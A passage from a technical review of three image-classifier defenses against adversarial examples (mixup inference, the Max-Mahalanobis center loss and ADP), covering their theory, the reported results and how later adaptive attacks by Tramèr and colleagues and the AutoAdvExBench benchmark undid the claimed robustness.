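A blend of 70% cat and 30% truck therefore has the target 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for truck. The ratio is a random draw from a Beta distribution with parameter $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 1$, the value in the Tsinghua group's code, every ratio between 0 and 1 is equally likely. With a small $\alpha$, most ratios are close to 0 or 1, so most blends are nearly ordinary images.

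Mixup is meant to produce a network whose output changes linearly as the input moves from one image to another. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the test error of an 18-layer network from 5.6% to 4.2%. Zhang and colleagues also tested networks at points between pairs of training images. The mixup network predicted a class that matched neither image less often than an ordinary network did, and its gradients there were smaller.

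Mixup training constrains a model's output only along the straight lines between images. An adversarial change moves an image off those lines, in a direction that training blends almost never cover. Zhang and colleagues list better robustness to adversarial examples among mixup's benefits, but the model's straight-line behavior between images doesn't imply it.

### Blending at prediction time

Mixup inference tries to use the straight-line behavior during prediction. Given an input $x$, the system draws $N$ clean images $s_1, \dots, s_N$ at random, blends each with $x$ at a fixed ratio and averages the network's output $F$ over the blends:

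$$F_{\text{MI}}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} F(\tilde x_n), \qquad \tilde x_n = \lambda x + (1-\lambda)\, s_n .$$

The system first classifies $x$ without blending, because the choice of $s_n$ depends on the predicted class. MI-PL (predicted label) draws images from that class, and MI-OL (other label) draws images from all the other classes. If $x$ is adversarial, the predicted class is wrong, so MI-PL blends in images of that class and MI-OL avoids them.

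Pang and colleagues give two reasons why blending should help. One is perturbation shrinkage. If $x = x_0 + \delta$, where $x_0$ is the clean image and $\delta$ is the attacker's change, the blend contains only $\lambda\delta$. With $\lambda = 0.6$, a change of 8/255 shrinks to 4.8/255.

The other is input transfer. The attacker computed $\delta$ for the neighborhood of $x_0$, and blending moves the input far outside it. For example, blending a pixel of value 0.5 with one of value 0.8 gives 0.62, a shift of about 31/255, which is nearly four times the largest change the attacker may make to a pixel. If the effect of $\delta$ is local, it should mostly disappear after the blend.

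Shrinking the attacker's change helps less than it seems to, because the blend contains only $\lambda x_0$, so the evidence for the true class shrinks by the same factor. If the network were exactly linear even for perturbed images, the average output under MI-OL would be 0.6 times the unblended output, plus 0.4 spread evenly over the nine classes the network had not predicted, or about 0.044 each. Multiplying by 0.6 doesn't change which class has the highest probability. Adding 0.044 can, but only if the predicted class led the runner-up by less than 0.044/0.6, or about 0.074, and it would overturn narrow correct predictions as readily as narrow wrong ones. Mixup inference therefore needs the network to be linear between clean images but to respond nonlinearly to the attacker's change.

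### An ideal network

Pang and colleagues build this assumption into their analysis by splitting the output into two parts:

$$F(x_0 + \delta) = H(x_0) + G(\delta; x_0).$$

$H$ is the ideal mixup network. It gives probability 1 to the true class of a clean image and is exactly linear on blends. $G$ is whatever change the perturbation causes at that point. For a blend, with $\tilde x_0 = \lambda x_0 + (1-\lambda)s$ as its unperturbed version, the output is

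$$F(\tilde x) = \lambda H(x_0) + (1-\lambda) H(s) + G(\lambda\delta; \tilde x_0).$$

The table gives the calculated values for ten classes and $\lambda = 0.6$. The values for adversarial images are for the defense's best case, in which blending completely removes the perturbation's effect, so the last term is zero.

| Input and version | True class | Class the attacker caused | Each remaining class |
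|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, MI-OL | 0.6 | none | 0.044 |
| Clean, MI-PL | 1 | none | 0 |
| Adversarial, MI-OL | 0.644 | 0 | 0.044 |
| Adversarial, MI-PL | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |

In this best case both versions restore the correct answer, but MI-OL leaves a much wider margin on adversarial images. MI-PL doesn't change the output on clean images, while on adversarial ones the probability of the predicted class drops sharply, in the table from near 1 to 0.4, so the size of the drop can be used to detect adversarial inputs. The code that Pang and colleagues released includes a combined version, which uses MI-PL to decide whether an input is adversarial and has a separate blending ratio for MI-OL. The threshold in its example command is 0.2.

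The clean row for MI-OL also shows how close a real network is to the ideal one. An ideal network would lose no clean accuracy, because the blended-in images contribute at most 0.4 in total, even if they all happen to come from one class, while the true class gets 0.6. The strongest real network lost 5.5 points, from 89.7% to 84.2%, so its behavior between images differed noticeably from what the theory assumes.

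### The robustness improving condition

The central theoretical statement is what Pang and colleagues call the robustness improving condition. For an adversarial image, blending should raise the probability of the true class $y$ and lower the probability of the wrong class $\hat y$ that the network predicted. Substituting the formulas above for MI-OL with $K$ classes gives

$$G_y(\delta; x_0) - \mathbb{E}\big[G_y(\lambda\delta; \tilde x_0)\big] < -(1-\lambda)\frac{K-2}{K-1}, \qquad G_{\hat y}(\delta; x_0) - \mathbb{E}\big[G_{\hat y}(\lambda\delta; \tilde x_0)\big] > 0,$$

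where the expectation is over the random images. With ten classes and $\lambda = 0.6$, the right side of the first inequality is about $-0.356$. This is the cost of blending, since the other images take up 0.4 of the input and give back only 0.044 to the true class. Blending has to undo more than 0.356 of the damage to the true class before that class gains anything.

A network can meet this condition and still give the wrong answer. Suppose that without blending, the attack changes the network's prediction from certainty in the true class to certainty in the wrong one, and that with blending, the perturbation still moves a probability of $s$ from the true class to the wrong class. The true class then has $0.644 - s$ and the wrong class has $s$. The condition holds whenever $s$ is below 0.644, but the prediction is correct only if $s$ is below 0.322. Between these values, blending improves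 both probabilities but doesn't correct the prediction.

The bigger problem is that $G$ depends on $\delta$. Pang and colleagues check the condition by measuring the two changes on adversarial examples from a given attack, so the check covers only the perturbations that attack found. A robustness guarantee would need a bound on $G(\lambda\delta; \tilde x_0)$ for every $\delta$ within the limit, and the analysis doesn't include one. An attacker who knows about the blending can search directly for a $\delta$ that makes $G$ large.

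Such an attacker doesn't have to fool the network on the unblended image. If the network still predicts the true class there, MI-OL leaves that class out of the images it draws, and the attacker's class gets the extra 0.044 instead. In the ideal network, moving a probability of 0.278 is then enough to change the answer, compared with 0.322 if the attack also fools the network on the unblended image. The condition doesn't cover this case, because it assumes the network already gets the unblended image wrong.

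### Interpolated adversarial training and the claimed results

The strongest results came from a base network that was already fairly robust. Lamb, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Interpolated Adversarial Training*, had combined mixup with adversarial training to reduce the loss of clean accuracy that adversarial training causes. Each training step has four parts:

1. Blend a batch of clean images as in mixup and compute the loss.
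2. Run an attack such as PGD to make an adversarial version of the batch.
3. Blend the adversarial images with one another, keeping the original labels and mixing them in the same ratio, and compute the loss again.
4. Average the two losses and update the weights.

On CIFAR-10, Lamb and colleagues reported that adversarial training raised the error on clean images from 4.43% to 12.32%, while their method raised it only to 6.45%. They also reported that their method was as robust as adversarial training, which they tested with PGD of up to 1,000 steps, larger perturbation limits and attacks without access to the weights. The Tsinghua group trained its own version, a 50-layer network, on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images. Its clean error was 10.3%, so the accuracy benefit was smaller than Lamb and colleagues had found.

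Pang and colleagues then added MI-OL to this network at prediction time. The percentages below are for CIFAR-10 and a limit of 8/255.

| | Clean images | Attack on the network without blending | Their adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolated adversarial training | 89.7 | 42.5 | not applicable |
| The same with MI-OL | 84.2 | about 63 | about 57 |

The 42.5% and the 63% come from attacks on the same network, but the first attack was white-box and the second was oblivious. The gain of about 21 points shows that blending disrupts perturbations made for a different classifier. Many random changes to an image would do that to some extent. The group's code compares mixup inference with several of them, including Gaussian noise, rotation, and the random resizing and cropping methods of two earlier defenses. Under an oblivious attack, this comparison can show which change best disrupts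 a ready-made perturbation, but not which would stop an attacker who planned for it.

Without adversarial training, the results were much worse. On a network trained with mixup alone, MI-OL reached only 18.3% accuracy under oblivious attack, which doesn't take the blending into account. The theory describes this network most directly, because it behaves linearly between images and has no other source of robustness. If moving to a distant blend removed most of the effect of adversarial perturbations, MI-OL should have classified most of the attacked images correctly here. The high figures for the other network therefore depend a lot on its adversarial training.

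### What was wrong with the adaptive attack

Because mixup inference draws its blending images at random, the usual answer is to attack its average behavior. Tramèr and colleagues call this technique expectation over transformation, after the 2018 work that introduced it. If $F(x; r)$ is the output for one random draw $r$, the attacker makes $m$ draws and takes one step using the average of their gradients:

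$$g(x) = \frac{\nabla_x F(x; r_1) + \dots + \nabla_x F(x; r_m)}{m}.$$

The next step uses new draws. The noise from individual draws partly cancels, leaving the direction that works for most of them.

Pang and colleagues described their adaptive attack in two ways. In the appendix, it was a single PGD attack that estimated its gradient from several blends, which would have been close to the right method. In the main text, it ran PGD several times on the same image and averaged the finished perturbations. Tramèr and colleagues found from the source code that the experiments had used the averaged perturbations.

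Averaging the gradients gives a much stronger attack than averaging the perturbations. If three of five PGD runs push a pixel up by 8/255 and the other two push it down by 8/255, the averaged perturbation moves the pixel up by only 1.6/255, a fifth of the limit, and blending at 0.6 cuts this to less than 1/255. If the attacker instead averages the gradients and the average is positive at each step, the sign function turns even a small average into a full step, and the pixel ends at 8/255.

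Averaging finished perturbations can also combine perturbations that push towards different classes. An untargeted attack may push an image of a cat towards dog in one run and towards deer in the next, and the network may not classify the midpoint between the two perturbed images as either. The attack never checks the average, so it can't correct this.

There was already a sign of this in the published numbers. The adaptive attack left the adversarially trained network with about 57% accuracy, compared with about 63% under the oblivious attack. An attacker who knows the defense should do far better than one who ignores it, so Tramèr and colleagues saw the small gap as a warning sign. The group's code lets the adaptive attack use 1 to 30 samples, and its example command runs ten-step PGD. More samples can't repair the method, because each additional perturbation goes into the same average.

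### The attack through the blending step

The attack in the 2020 study was simple. Blending is a weighted sum, so its derivative is just $\lambda$, and the gradient of the defended system's output is

$$\nabla_x \hat z(x) = \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \nabla z(\tilde x_n),$$

where $z$ is the network's vector of logits. The shrinkage factor $\lambda$ appears here only as a constant that makes all gradients smaller by the same proportion, and PGD discards it when it takes the sign.

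Tramèr and colleagues attacked the group's released code with 50 steps of PGD, using a step size of 1/255 and the original limit of 8/255. They backpropagated through the complete blending step, used as many blends as the defense used for its predictions, and drew new images to blend at every step and again for the final test. A pixel needs 16 steps to cross its whole allowed range, so 50 steps avoided the limited reach that had weakened the ADP evaluation.

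Accuracy fell to 43.9%. They point out that they did not need expectation over transformation as a separate tool. This is probably because the defense already averages over its own blends, so one backward pass through the whole system returns an averaged gradient. Averaging over several complete runs would make the gradient even more stable, but they leave open whether that would lower the accuracy further.

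The result is 1.4 points above the 42.5% that the base network reaches without blending, whereas the gain had appeared to be about 21 points in the oblivious evaluation. The 1.4 points may be sampling noise. If the test used 1,000 images, as the group's example commands for its comparison methods do, an accuracy of 44% would have a standard error of about 1.6 points. Tramèr and colleagues also say that more steps or repetitions would probably reduce the figure, and that they stopped because blending makes the attack require so much computation. With 15 blends, 50 steps take 750 forward and backward passes per image, compared with 50 for an attack on the base network.

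Repetitions are harder to use here than against ADP, because the same image may succeed with one set of random blends and fail with the next. The attacker has to estimate how often each candidate works and pick the one that works most often, which multiplies the computation again.

With blending, every prediction takes 15 passes through the network plus one for the unblended image, and clean accuracy falls by 5.5 points. These are large drawbacks for a gain of at most 1.4 points, which is all an adversarially trained network gets under a competent white-box attack. Someone who expects only attackers unaware of the blending might reasonably see more value in it, but robustness to those attackers is a much weaker claim than white-box robustness.

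### Mismatches and untested versions

The two papers describe the defense slightly differently. Pang and colleagues average the network's predicted probabilities, while Tramèr and colleagues describe averaging its logits. This can matter in principle, because a single blend with very large logits can dominate an average of logits, whereas a probability can't exceed 1. Tramèr and colleagues also give 15 blends for MI-OL and 5 for MI-PL, which differ from the numbers in the mixup inference paper. They state that $\lambda$ was 0.6 in all experiments, but the defense's code page specifies 0.6 for the adversarially trained network and 0.5 for the one trained with mixup alone. Because they attacked the released code, they more likely misdescribed the defense than tested a different version, and none of these differences is large enough to explain a fall from 57% to 43.9%.

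A more important limit is that the 2020 study tested only MI-OL, on the advice of the Tsinghua group, and not MI-PL or the combined version with its detector. The same attack should apply to MI-PL, which also averages the network's output over weighted sums.

*AutoAdvExBench* (2025), a benchmark whose first author is Nicholas Carlini, provides some later evidence from automated attacks. Language-model agents received the code of published defenses and tried to break them by writing attack programs. They first got the defense running, then made it differentiable, tried a single gradient step and extended it to PGD. The benchmark counts a defense as broken when its accuracy under attack is below half of its clean accuracy, with perturbations limited to 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

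Each of the three mixup inference entries was broken by at least one agent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reduced accuracy on one of them from 93.4% to 1.9%, and four of the other agents reduced it to between 3.8% and 16.2%. On another, the best agent reduced accuracy from 90.0% to 32.5%, while the only other agent with a listed result reduced it to 86.7%. These agents were not strong attackers in general, as the best ensemble of agents in the later conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* broke only 37% of the defenses in real research code.

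The results table doesn't identify the base networks, so the 32.5% isn't directly comparable with the 43.9% from the 2020 study. The clean accuracy of 90.0% is close to the 89.7% of the group's adversarially trained network, but that is weak evidence that the two networks are the same. If they are, the agent's attack confirms that accuracy under attack can fall below 43.9%. The benchmark's creators also warn that they may have simplified some defenses or chosen poor settings, and that a successful attack in the benchmark is not a definitive break.

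None of these entries tests the detector separately. To evade it, an attacker has to keep the predicted class's probability from dropping when MI-PL blends in other images of that class. As with ADP's diversity detector, the attacker can add this drop to the loss and minimize it along with the probability of the true class. In the ideal network, the drop for an adversarial image is large only because the perturbation stops working in the blends. An attack through the blending step looks for a perturbation that keeps working there, which would also reduce the drop.

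## The Max-Mahalanobis center loss: pulling each class towards a fixed point

ADP and mixup inference keep softmax cross-entropy as the basis of training, but the third Tsinghua defense, the Max-Mahalanobis center (MMC) loss, replaces it. An ordinary classifier turns an image into a list of numbers, called features, and a final layer with trainable weights turns the features into one logit per class. An MMC network has no trainable final layer. Before training, Pang and colleagues give each class a fixed point in feature space, called its center. The loss pulls the features of each training image towards the center of its class.

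### The centers and the loss

Let $z$ be the features of an image, a list of $d$ numbers, and $\mu_i$ the center of class $i$. The loss for an image of class $y$ is half the squared distance between its features and its center, and the network predicts the class whose center is nearest:

$$L_{\text{MMC}}(z, y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\|z - \mu_y\|_2^2, \qquad \text{prediction} = \arg\min_i \|z - \mu_i\|_2 .$$

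All centers have the same length, 10 in the main experiments. Pang and colleagues place them so that the smallest angle between any two is as large as possible. Two centers then point in opposite directions, three form an equilateral triangle, and four form a regular tetrahedron.

The general recipe builds the centers one at a time. The first is a unit vector along the first axis. Each later center has coordinates chosen to make its inner product with every earlier center equal to $-1/(K-1)$, where $K$ is the number of classes, and one more coordinate that brings its length to 1. The last step multiplies every center by 10. With ten classes, the first center is $(10, 0, 0, \dots)$ and the second is about $(-1.1, 9.9, 0, \dots)$. The recipe works if the features have at least $K-1$ dimensions.

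The centers are equally spaced, so the cat center is as far from the dog center as from the truck center. Pang and colleagues concede that this may work poorly for datasets with many related classes. They sketch a hierarchical version that puts the centers of related classes near one another, but leave the experiments for later.

Fixing the centers rules out a useless solution that an earlier method, the center loss, allows. The center loss also pulls features towards class centers, but it updates the centers during training. On its own, it is zero when all features and centers shrink to zero, so its users have to combine it with cross-entropy.

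The centers come from Max-Mahalanobis linear discriminant analysis (MMLDA), which the group published in 2018. MMLDA assumes that the features of each class form a Gaussian cloud around the class center, with the same spread for every class. In slides on the method, Pang, Du and Zhu (2019) approximate its robustness as half the smallest Mahalanobis distance between two classes, which is the distance measured in units of the clouds' spread. Placing the centers as far apart as possible maximizes this value. MMLDA trains with a softmax over the distances, but the MMC loss drops the softmax.

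### The argument from sample density

Schmidt and others found that learning a robust classifier can take far more training examples than learning an ordinary one. Because collecting more images is expensive, Pang and colleagues propose packing the features of the existing images more tightly, so that each image has enough close neighbors for the network to learn reliable predictions around it. They define sample density as the number of training images whose features fall in a small region, divided by the region's volume. Each region is a set of points with nearly the same loss.

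They object that softmax cross-entropy depends only on the differences between logits. With an ordinary final layer, points with the same loss and the same wrong class as the main rival form approximately a flat plane that extends without limit. The loss does not push the features to gather anywhere on this plane.

They also analyze a broader family of softmax losses in which each class has its own spread. They find that either the loss can't reach zero, or it approaches zero only as the features move further and further out, where the points become sparse.

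Under the MMC loss, the points with equal loss form a sphere around the center, and the sphere shrinks as the loss falls. Theorem 2 gives the resulting density at a point of class $k$ with loss $C$:

$$\text{SD}(z) \propto \frac{N_k\, \varphi\!\left(\frac{C - C_k}{S_k}\right)}{S_k\, C^{\frac{d-1}{2}}}.$$

$N_k$ is the number of training images in the class, $C_k$ and $S_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of their losses, and $\varphi$ is the bell curve of the normal distribution. As $C$ approaches zero, the denominator shrinks and the density rises steeply. The corresponding formula for cross-entropy uses only the number of images in class $k$ that share the same strongest rival class. On ImageNet, which has 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes, that is fewer than two images on average, compared with about 1,300 for MMC.

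The proof multiplies the sphere's surface by the change in loss when it should use the change in radius, so the exponent should be $(d-2)/2$. This doesn't affect the conclusion when there are many feature dimensions. A more important limitation is that Pang and colleagues assume the losses within a class follow a normal distribution, which always leaves some images with a loss near zero. The theorem describes how tightly those images are packed, but it doesn't show that training will bring images to a loss near zero.

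### Why dense features are not enough

The theorem describes where the features of unaltered training images end up. Robustness depends on how far the features move when someone alters an image slightly, and therefore on how the network behaves between and around the training images. A network could map every training image exactly to its class center, with the highest possible density, and still map a slightly altered copy to the center of another class.

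The geometry gives a sense of the scale. For ten classes and centers of length 10, the squared distance between any two centers is

$$\|\mu_i - \mu_j\|_2^2 = 2 \cdot 10^2 \cdot \frac{10}{9} \approx 222,$$

so the centers are about 14.9 apart, and features on their own center must move about 7.5 to reach the boundary with another class. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. Changing all of them by 8/255 moves the image by a Euclidean distance of about 1.74. If the network stretches such a change by a factor of 4.3 in the right direction, the prediction changes. Nothing in the MMC loss limits this stretching. Putting the centers further apart wouldn't help by itself either, because the network could multiply all its features by the same factor, and the effect of the attacker's change would grow with them.

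The link to Schmidt's result is also weak. That result concerns the number of training images, and moving the features of the same images closer together adds no new ones. Tramèr and colleagues remark that much of the theory in the MMC paper is unrelated to the defense and is not needed to evaluate it.

None of this proves that MMC networks are fragile. Training with compact, well-separated features might happen to produce smoother networks, but experiments are needed to find out.

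### The claimed results

Pang and colleagues trained a 32-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with each of several losses and attacked each network with PGD in steps of 2/255. The table gives accuracy in percent. L-GM, another earlier loss, also models features as Gaussian clouds, but its centers are trainable.

| Training loss | Clean | Untargeted, 50 steps, 8/255 | Targeted, 50 steps, 8/255 | Untargeted, 50 steps, 16/255 | Targeted, 50 steps, 16/255 |
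|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | 92.9 | 3.6 | ≤ 1 | 2.6 | ≤ 1 |
| Center loss (with cross-entropy) | 92.8 | 4.3 | ≤ 1 | 2.9 | ≤ 1 |
| MMLDA | 92.4 | 9.7 | ≤ 1 | 5.5 | ≤ 1 |
| L-GM | 92.5 | 4.9 | 8.9 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| MMC | 92.7 | 24.8 | 26.6 | 17.5 | 13.4 |

The MMC network kept 24.8% accuracy at 8/255 where the ordinary network kept 3.6%, with almost no loss of clean accuracy and little extra computation. Running PGD for 100 or 200 steps gave about the same result as 50. A 110-layer MMC network kept 31.4%, while extra depth did not help the cross-entropy network. Pang and colleagues took this as a sign that the MMC loss makes better use of a network's capacity. On CIFAR-100, the 32-layer MMC network kept 21.9% against 7.4% for cross-entropy.

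They also tested centers at random positions, and the network then kept 18.4% accuracy under the untargeted 50-step attack at 8/255. So about 15 of the 21 points that MMC gained over cross-entropy came from regression towards fixed points, and only about 6 from spacing those points optimally.

Some of the results don't depend on an attack. Under random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, the MMC network kept 69.3% accuracy, against the ordinary network's 52.0%. Under random rotations of up to 30 degrees, it kept 87.2%, against 83.5%. The 2020 re-test doesn't affect these figures or the clean accuracy.

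### Warning signs in the paper's own numbers

One check for gradient masking is to run an attack that uses no gradients. Pang and colleagues used SPSA, which estimates which way to move the image by nudging it in random directions and comparing the losses. The more directions it tries at each step (its batch size), the better its estimate. The MMC network's accuracy at 8/255 fell from 57% with a batch of 128 to 41% with 4,096 and 37% with 8,192.

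They read this as reassuring, since the accuracy was approaching the result of white-box PGD and SPSA never beat PGD. The fact that SPSA never beat PGD rules out one of the usual symptoms of gradient masking. But the last doubling of the batch still lowered accuracy by 4 points, so SPSA hadn't converged. At that rate, three more doublings would have brought accuracy down to about 25%, and there's no reason to expect the decline to stop there. SPSA also used the same objective as PGD, so if that objective was a poor guide to success, both attacks had the same flaw.

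With a perturbation limit of 16/255, the targeted PGD attack left 13.4% accuracy and the untargeted one 17.5%. On CIFAR-100 the gap was larger, at 8.0% against 15.7% for the 32-layer network. Any image that fooled the network in the targeted attack would also have counted as a success for the untargeted one, so the untargeted attack must have missed adversarial examples. Neither column is therefore a reliable measure of robustness. The ordinary network shows the same pattern on a smaller scale, so the problem isn't specific to MMC.

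The third sign comes from the Carlini and Wagner attack. To fool the MMC network, it needed changes with an average Euclidean size of 0.17, compared with 0.07 for the undefended network and 0.63 to 0.68 for ordinary adversarially trained networks. The MMC network therefore required changes about 2.4 times as large as the undefended network did, while the adversarially trained networks required changes at least 9 times as large. If a change of 0.17 were spread evenly over the image, each pixel value would change by only about 0.8/255. The attack doesn't spread its changes evenly, so this isn't a per-pixel limit, but the small size makes much real robustness at 8/255 seem unlikely.

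### Why cross-entropy stalls on these networks

An MMC network has no logits in the usual sense, but its negative squared distances to the class centers can serve as logits, so the nearest center gets the largest score. Tramèr and colleagues found these scores very unlike a typical classifier's, with the largest near 0 and the others near −200. Their formula omits the square, but unsquared distances would put the other scores near −15, so the scores they observed must have used squared distances.

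The geometry predicts these values. If an image's features are exactly at their class center, the true class scores 0 and each of the nine wrong classes scores −222. If the features are nine tenths of the way from the origin to the center, the scores are −1 and −201.

With a score of 0 for the true class and −222 for the others, softmax gives each wrong class a probability of about $e^{-222}$, or $10^{-96}$. The smallest positive number that 32-bit floating-point arithmetic can represent is about $10^{-45}$, so the computer rounds this probability to zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to each wrong class's score equals that probability. For the true class's score, the gradient is the true class's probability minus one, which also rounds to zero, so the attack gets no direction from the gradient.

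If the features move in a straight line from their own center towards a wrong one, this dead zone covers more than a quarter of the distance between the centers, or over half the way to the decision boundary. The gap between the two scores falls steadily from 222 at the start to 0 at the midpoint, where the prediction changes. The wrong class's probability stays at zero until the gap drops below about 103, and until then cross-entropy gives the attack no signal.

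A cross-entropy attack still fools many images because the features of real test images don't sit exactly on their centers, and PGD's random starting point also moves them. The images that resist the attack will tend to be those whose features are closest to their center, where the MMC loss has worked best. Random centers of length 10 are also about 200 apart in squared distance on average, so they produce the same dead zone. That would explain why random centers gave most of the apparent robustness, but only if the reported figures came from attacks on cross-entropy, which is disputed.

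The scores reminded Tramèr and colleagues of defensive distillation, an earlier defense that also produced extreme logits. Carlini and Wagner had broken it in 2016 by dividing the logits by a large constant. The division doesn't change any prediction, because the same class still has the highest score, so a sound evaluation shouldn't be sensitive to it. Tramèr and colleagues found it worrying that here the division alone reduced accuracy under attack from 24% to 18%.

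The symmetry of the centers may explain why rescaling didn't help more, though this is conjecture. Dividing by 100 reduces the gap of 222 to 2.2, which gives each wrong class a probability of about 5% and fixes the rounding problem. It also makes the attack pull almost equally towards all nine wrong classes. Their centers add up to the exact opposite of the true center, so an equal pull towards all nine moves the features straight back towards the origin, where all ten classes tie. The origin is 10 units away, compared with 7.5 for the boundary with any single wrong class. In practice one wrong class will soon get ahead of the others, but an attack that starts towards the origin may use up part of its budget before it heads for a single class.

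### The attack on each center in turn

Tramèr and colleagues then dropped the softmax from the attack. They picked a wrong class $i$ and used PGD to minimize

$$L(x) = \|g(x) - \mu_i\|_2^2,$$

where $g(x)$ is their notation for the features $z$. Running this as a multi-targeted attack on all nine wrong classes brought accuracy below 0.5% at a limit of 0.031.

The table shows why this objective works so much better than the alternatives. It describes an image whose features lie exactly at their own class's center, the hardest case for the attacker. The pulls in the last two rows are for half the squared distance, as in the MMC loss.

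| What the attack does | Pull on the features at the start | Does reaching the optimum guarantee a wrong answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Raises the cross-entropy of the true class | None, after rounding | Yes |
| Raises the distance to the true center | None | No |
| Lowers the distance to one wrong center | 14.9, towards that center | Yes |
| Lowers the distance to a wrong center minus the distance to the true one | 14.9, towards that center | Yes |

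An attacker can minimize the squared distance between an input's features and the center of a wrong class. The gradient with respect to the features is largest when they are furthest from that center, and it becomes small only when they are close to it, by which time the prediction has changed. The attacker needs no new technique and no knowledge of the density theory.

The second row is the objective that Pang and colleagues describe for their untargeted PGD. Besides its weak start, it has the problem that features can move away from their center without getting closer to any other. If the attack doubles the length of features that start at their center, they end up 10 units from it, further than the 7.5 units to the nearest boundary, but the network becomes more certain of the correct class. This can happen because the MMC loss fixes the length of the centers but not of the features (the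 group's later hypersphere embedding fixes both). The attack can also waste some of its perturbation on feature dimensions that the centers don't use, since ten centers span only nine.

Elsewhere in their study, Tramèr and colleagues call such a loss inconsistent, because the input that maximizes it isn't necessarily a successful attack. They don't make this criticism of the MMC evaluation.

The fourth row is the margin between the two classes. Because all centers have the same length, the squared terms cancel, and with the factor of one half the margin simplifies to $z \cdot (\mu_y - \mu_i)$. This is linear in the features, so its gradient with respect to them never vanishes, and it drops below zero exactly when the wrong center becomes the nearer one. Tramèr and colleagues leave it to readers to test whether PGD with a margin loss would also bring accuracy close to zero, but the algebra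 suggests that it would.

The figure of under 0.5% is for the MMC loss alone, without the adversarial training that Pang and colleagues also combined it with. It is lower than the 3.6% that the ordinary network kept under untargeted PGD in the original table, and about the same as the 1% or less that the ordinary network kept under targeted PGD. So the entire reported gain in white-box robustness disappeared.

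### Did the original paper test adaptive attacks?

Tramèr and colleagues report finding no adaptive analysis in the MMC paper and write that its evaluation used standard attacks, such as PGD, that maximize cross-entropy. The published ICLR paper contradicts both statements. Section 4.2 is titled "Adaptive attacks for the MMC loss", the MMC figures in the main results table come from adaptive versions of the attacks, according to a note there, and Appendix B.4 contains four adaptive objectives. An earlier preprint had the same appendix, so Pang and colleagues didn't add these objectives at the last minute.

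Two of the four objectives are for untargeted attacks and two are for targeted ones. In the simpler pair, the attack either raises the MMC loss for the true class or lowers it for a chosen target class. The other pair uses the difference between the two losses. Pang and colleagues write that the simple untargeted objective is best for reducing confidence in the true label, while the difference is best for making the classifier predict a wrong label. However, they used the simple pair for PGD and SPSA and the difference only for the Carlini and Wagner attack. The accuracy tables count wrong predictions, so by their own analysis PGD had the less suitable objective.

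The targeted version is the objective from the 2020 study, apart from a factor of one half that disappears when PGD takes the sign of the gradient. Pang and colleagues reported 26.6% accuracy with this objective, while Tramèr and colleagues reported less than 0.5% at practically the same perturbation limit.

The number of targets could explain the whole difference. Pang and colleagues report an attack that aims at one target class per image, while Tramèr and colleagues tried all nine and counted the attack as successful if any of them worked. If 26.6% of images survived an attack on one target and the outcomes for different targets were independent, 7% would survive two targets, 1.9% three and 0.5% four. The outcomes aren't independent, since some images are harder to alter towards any class, but nine attempts could leave almost no survivors even if the outcomes were far from independent.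 An attack that can't get a truck classified as a frog could plausibly still get it classified as an automobile.

Too few steps are a less likely cause, because fifty steps of 2/255 can cross a pixel's whole allowed range several times, and the original accuracy didn't change with 100 or 200 steps. Restarts might have contributed. Pang and colleagues ran each PGD experiment several times from random starting points to make the results reliable, but they don't say whether they counted an image as fooled if any run succeeded or only checked that the overall accuracy was stable.

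The remaining possibility is that the code didn't do what the paper describes. The group's release, *Max Mahalanobis Training*, covers both the 2018 method and the MMC loss, and its listed software includes CleverHans 2.1.0, a library of ready-made attacks. PGD normally uses a variant of cross-entropy, as Pang and colleagues note, so the group would have had to change the standard attack to use the MMC objectives. If the runs behind the main table used the standard objective, the statement by Tramèr and colleagues would be correct about the experiments, though not about the paper's text.

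Two things suggest this. Tramèr and colleagues had studied the source code of every defense they attacked, and the 24% they started from, before rescaling the scores, nearly matches the 24.8% that Pang and colleagues report for their adaptive attack. The match is weak evidence, because the 24% may be the published figure rather than a new measurement. Mixup inference also provides a precedent, since its released code averaged finished perturbations although its appendix described averaging gradients.

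Pang and colleagues plotted adaptive and non-adaptive attacks on an MNIST network with two-dimensional features, and the adaptive attacks moved the features towards other classes much more efficiently. The team must therefore have had working MMC objectives for at least that experiment. The public record doesn't show which objective produced the main table.

Someone could easily test this directly by running the targeted attack on the released CIFAR-10 network with a single wrong class per image, using the code from the 2020 study. If about 27% of images survive, the number of targets explains the discrepancy and the original experiments did what the paper describes. If only a few percent survive, the original implementation was at fault.

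## The versions combined with adversarial training

Tramèr and colleagues attacked the ADP ensemble and the MMC network that the Tsinghua group had trained on clean images only. The group had also combined each defense with adversarial training and reported that the combinations beat adversarial training alone. The near-zero accuracies from the 2020 study don't carry over to these versions, because adversarial training makes a network fairly robust with or without a second defense. The question is whether ADP or the MMC loss adds to that robustness. The study did test mixup inference on an adversarially trained network, where it added at most 1.4 points.

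### ADP: a gain of three to six points

Pang and colleagues made the adversarial training images with either FGSM, the single-step attack, or PGD. The table gives the percent accuracy of the resulting three-member ensembles on CIFAR-10, with ADP trained on clean images for comparison. The perturbation limit is 0.04 for FGSM and 0.02 for the other attacks.

| Training | FGSM | BIM | PGD | MIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
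| ADP, clean images only | 46.2 | 31.0 | 30.4 | 35.9 |
| Adversarial training with FGSM | 39.3 | 19.9 | 24.2 | 24.5 |
| The same with ADP | 56.1 | 25.7 | 26.7 | 30.6 |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 43.2 | 27.8 | 32.8 | 32.7 |
| The same with ADP | 52.8 | 34.0 | 36.2 | 38.8 |

Adding ADP to PGD training raised accuracy by 3.4 points under PGD and by about 6 under BIM and MIM. Pang and colleagues conclude that the two methods complement each other.

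The FGSM rows don't fit that conclusion. Adding FGSM training to ADP lowered its accuracy under all three iterative attacks by 4 to 5 points. It is more likely that the numbers for ADP alone were too high than that FGSM training made the ensemble easier to fool. The ten-step attacks in the table left ADP alone with an accuracy of 30% or more at a limit of 0.02, but the 2020 study brought that ensemble to 0% at 0.01, so its true accuracy at 0.02 is also 0%.

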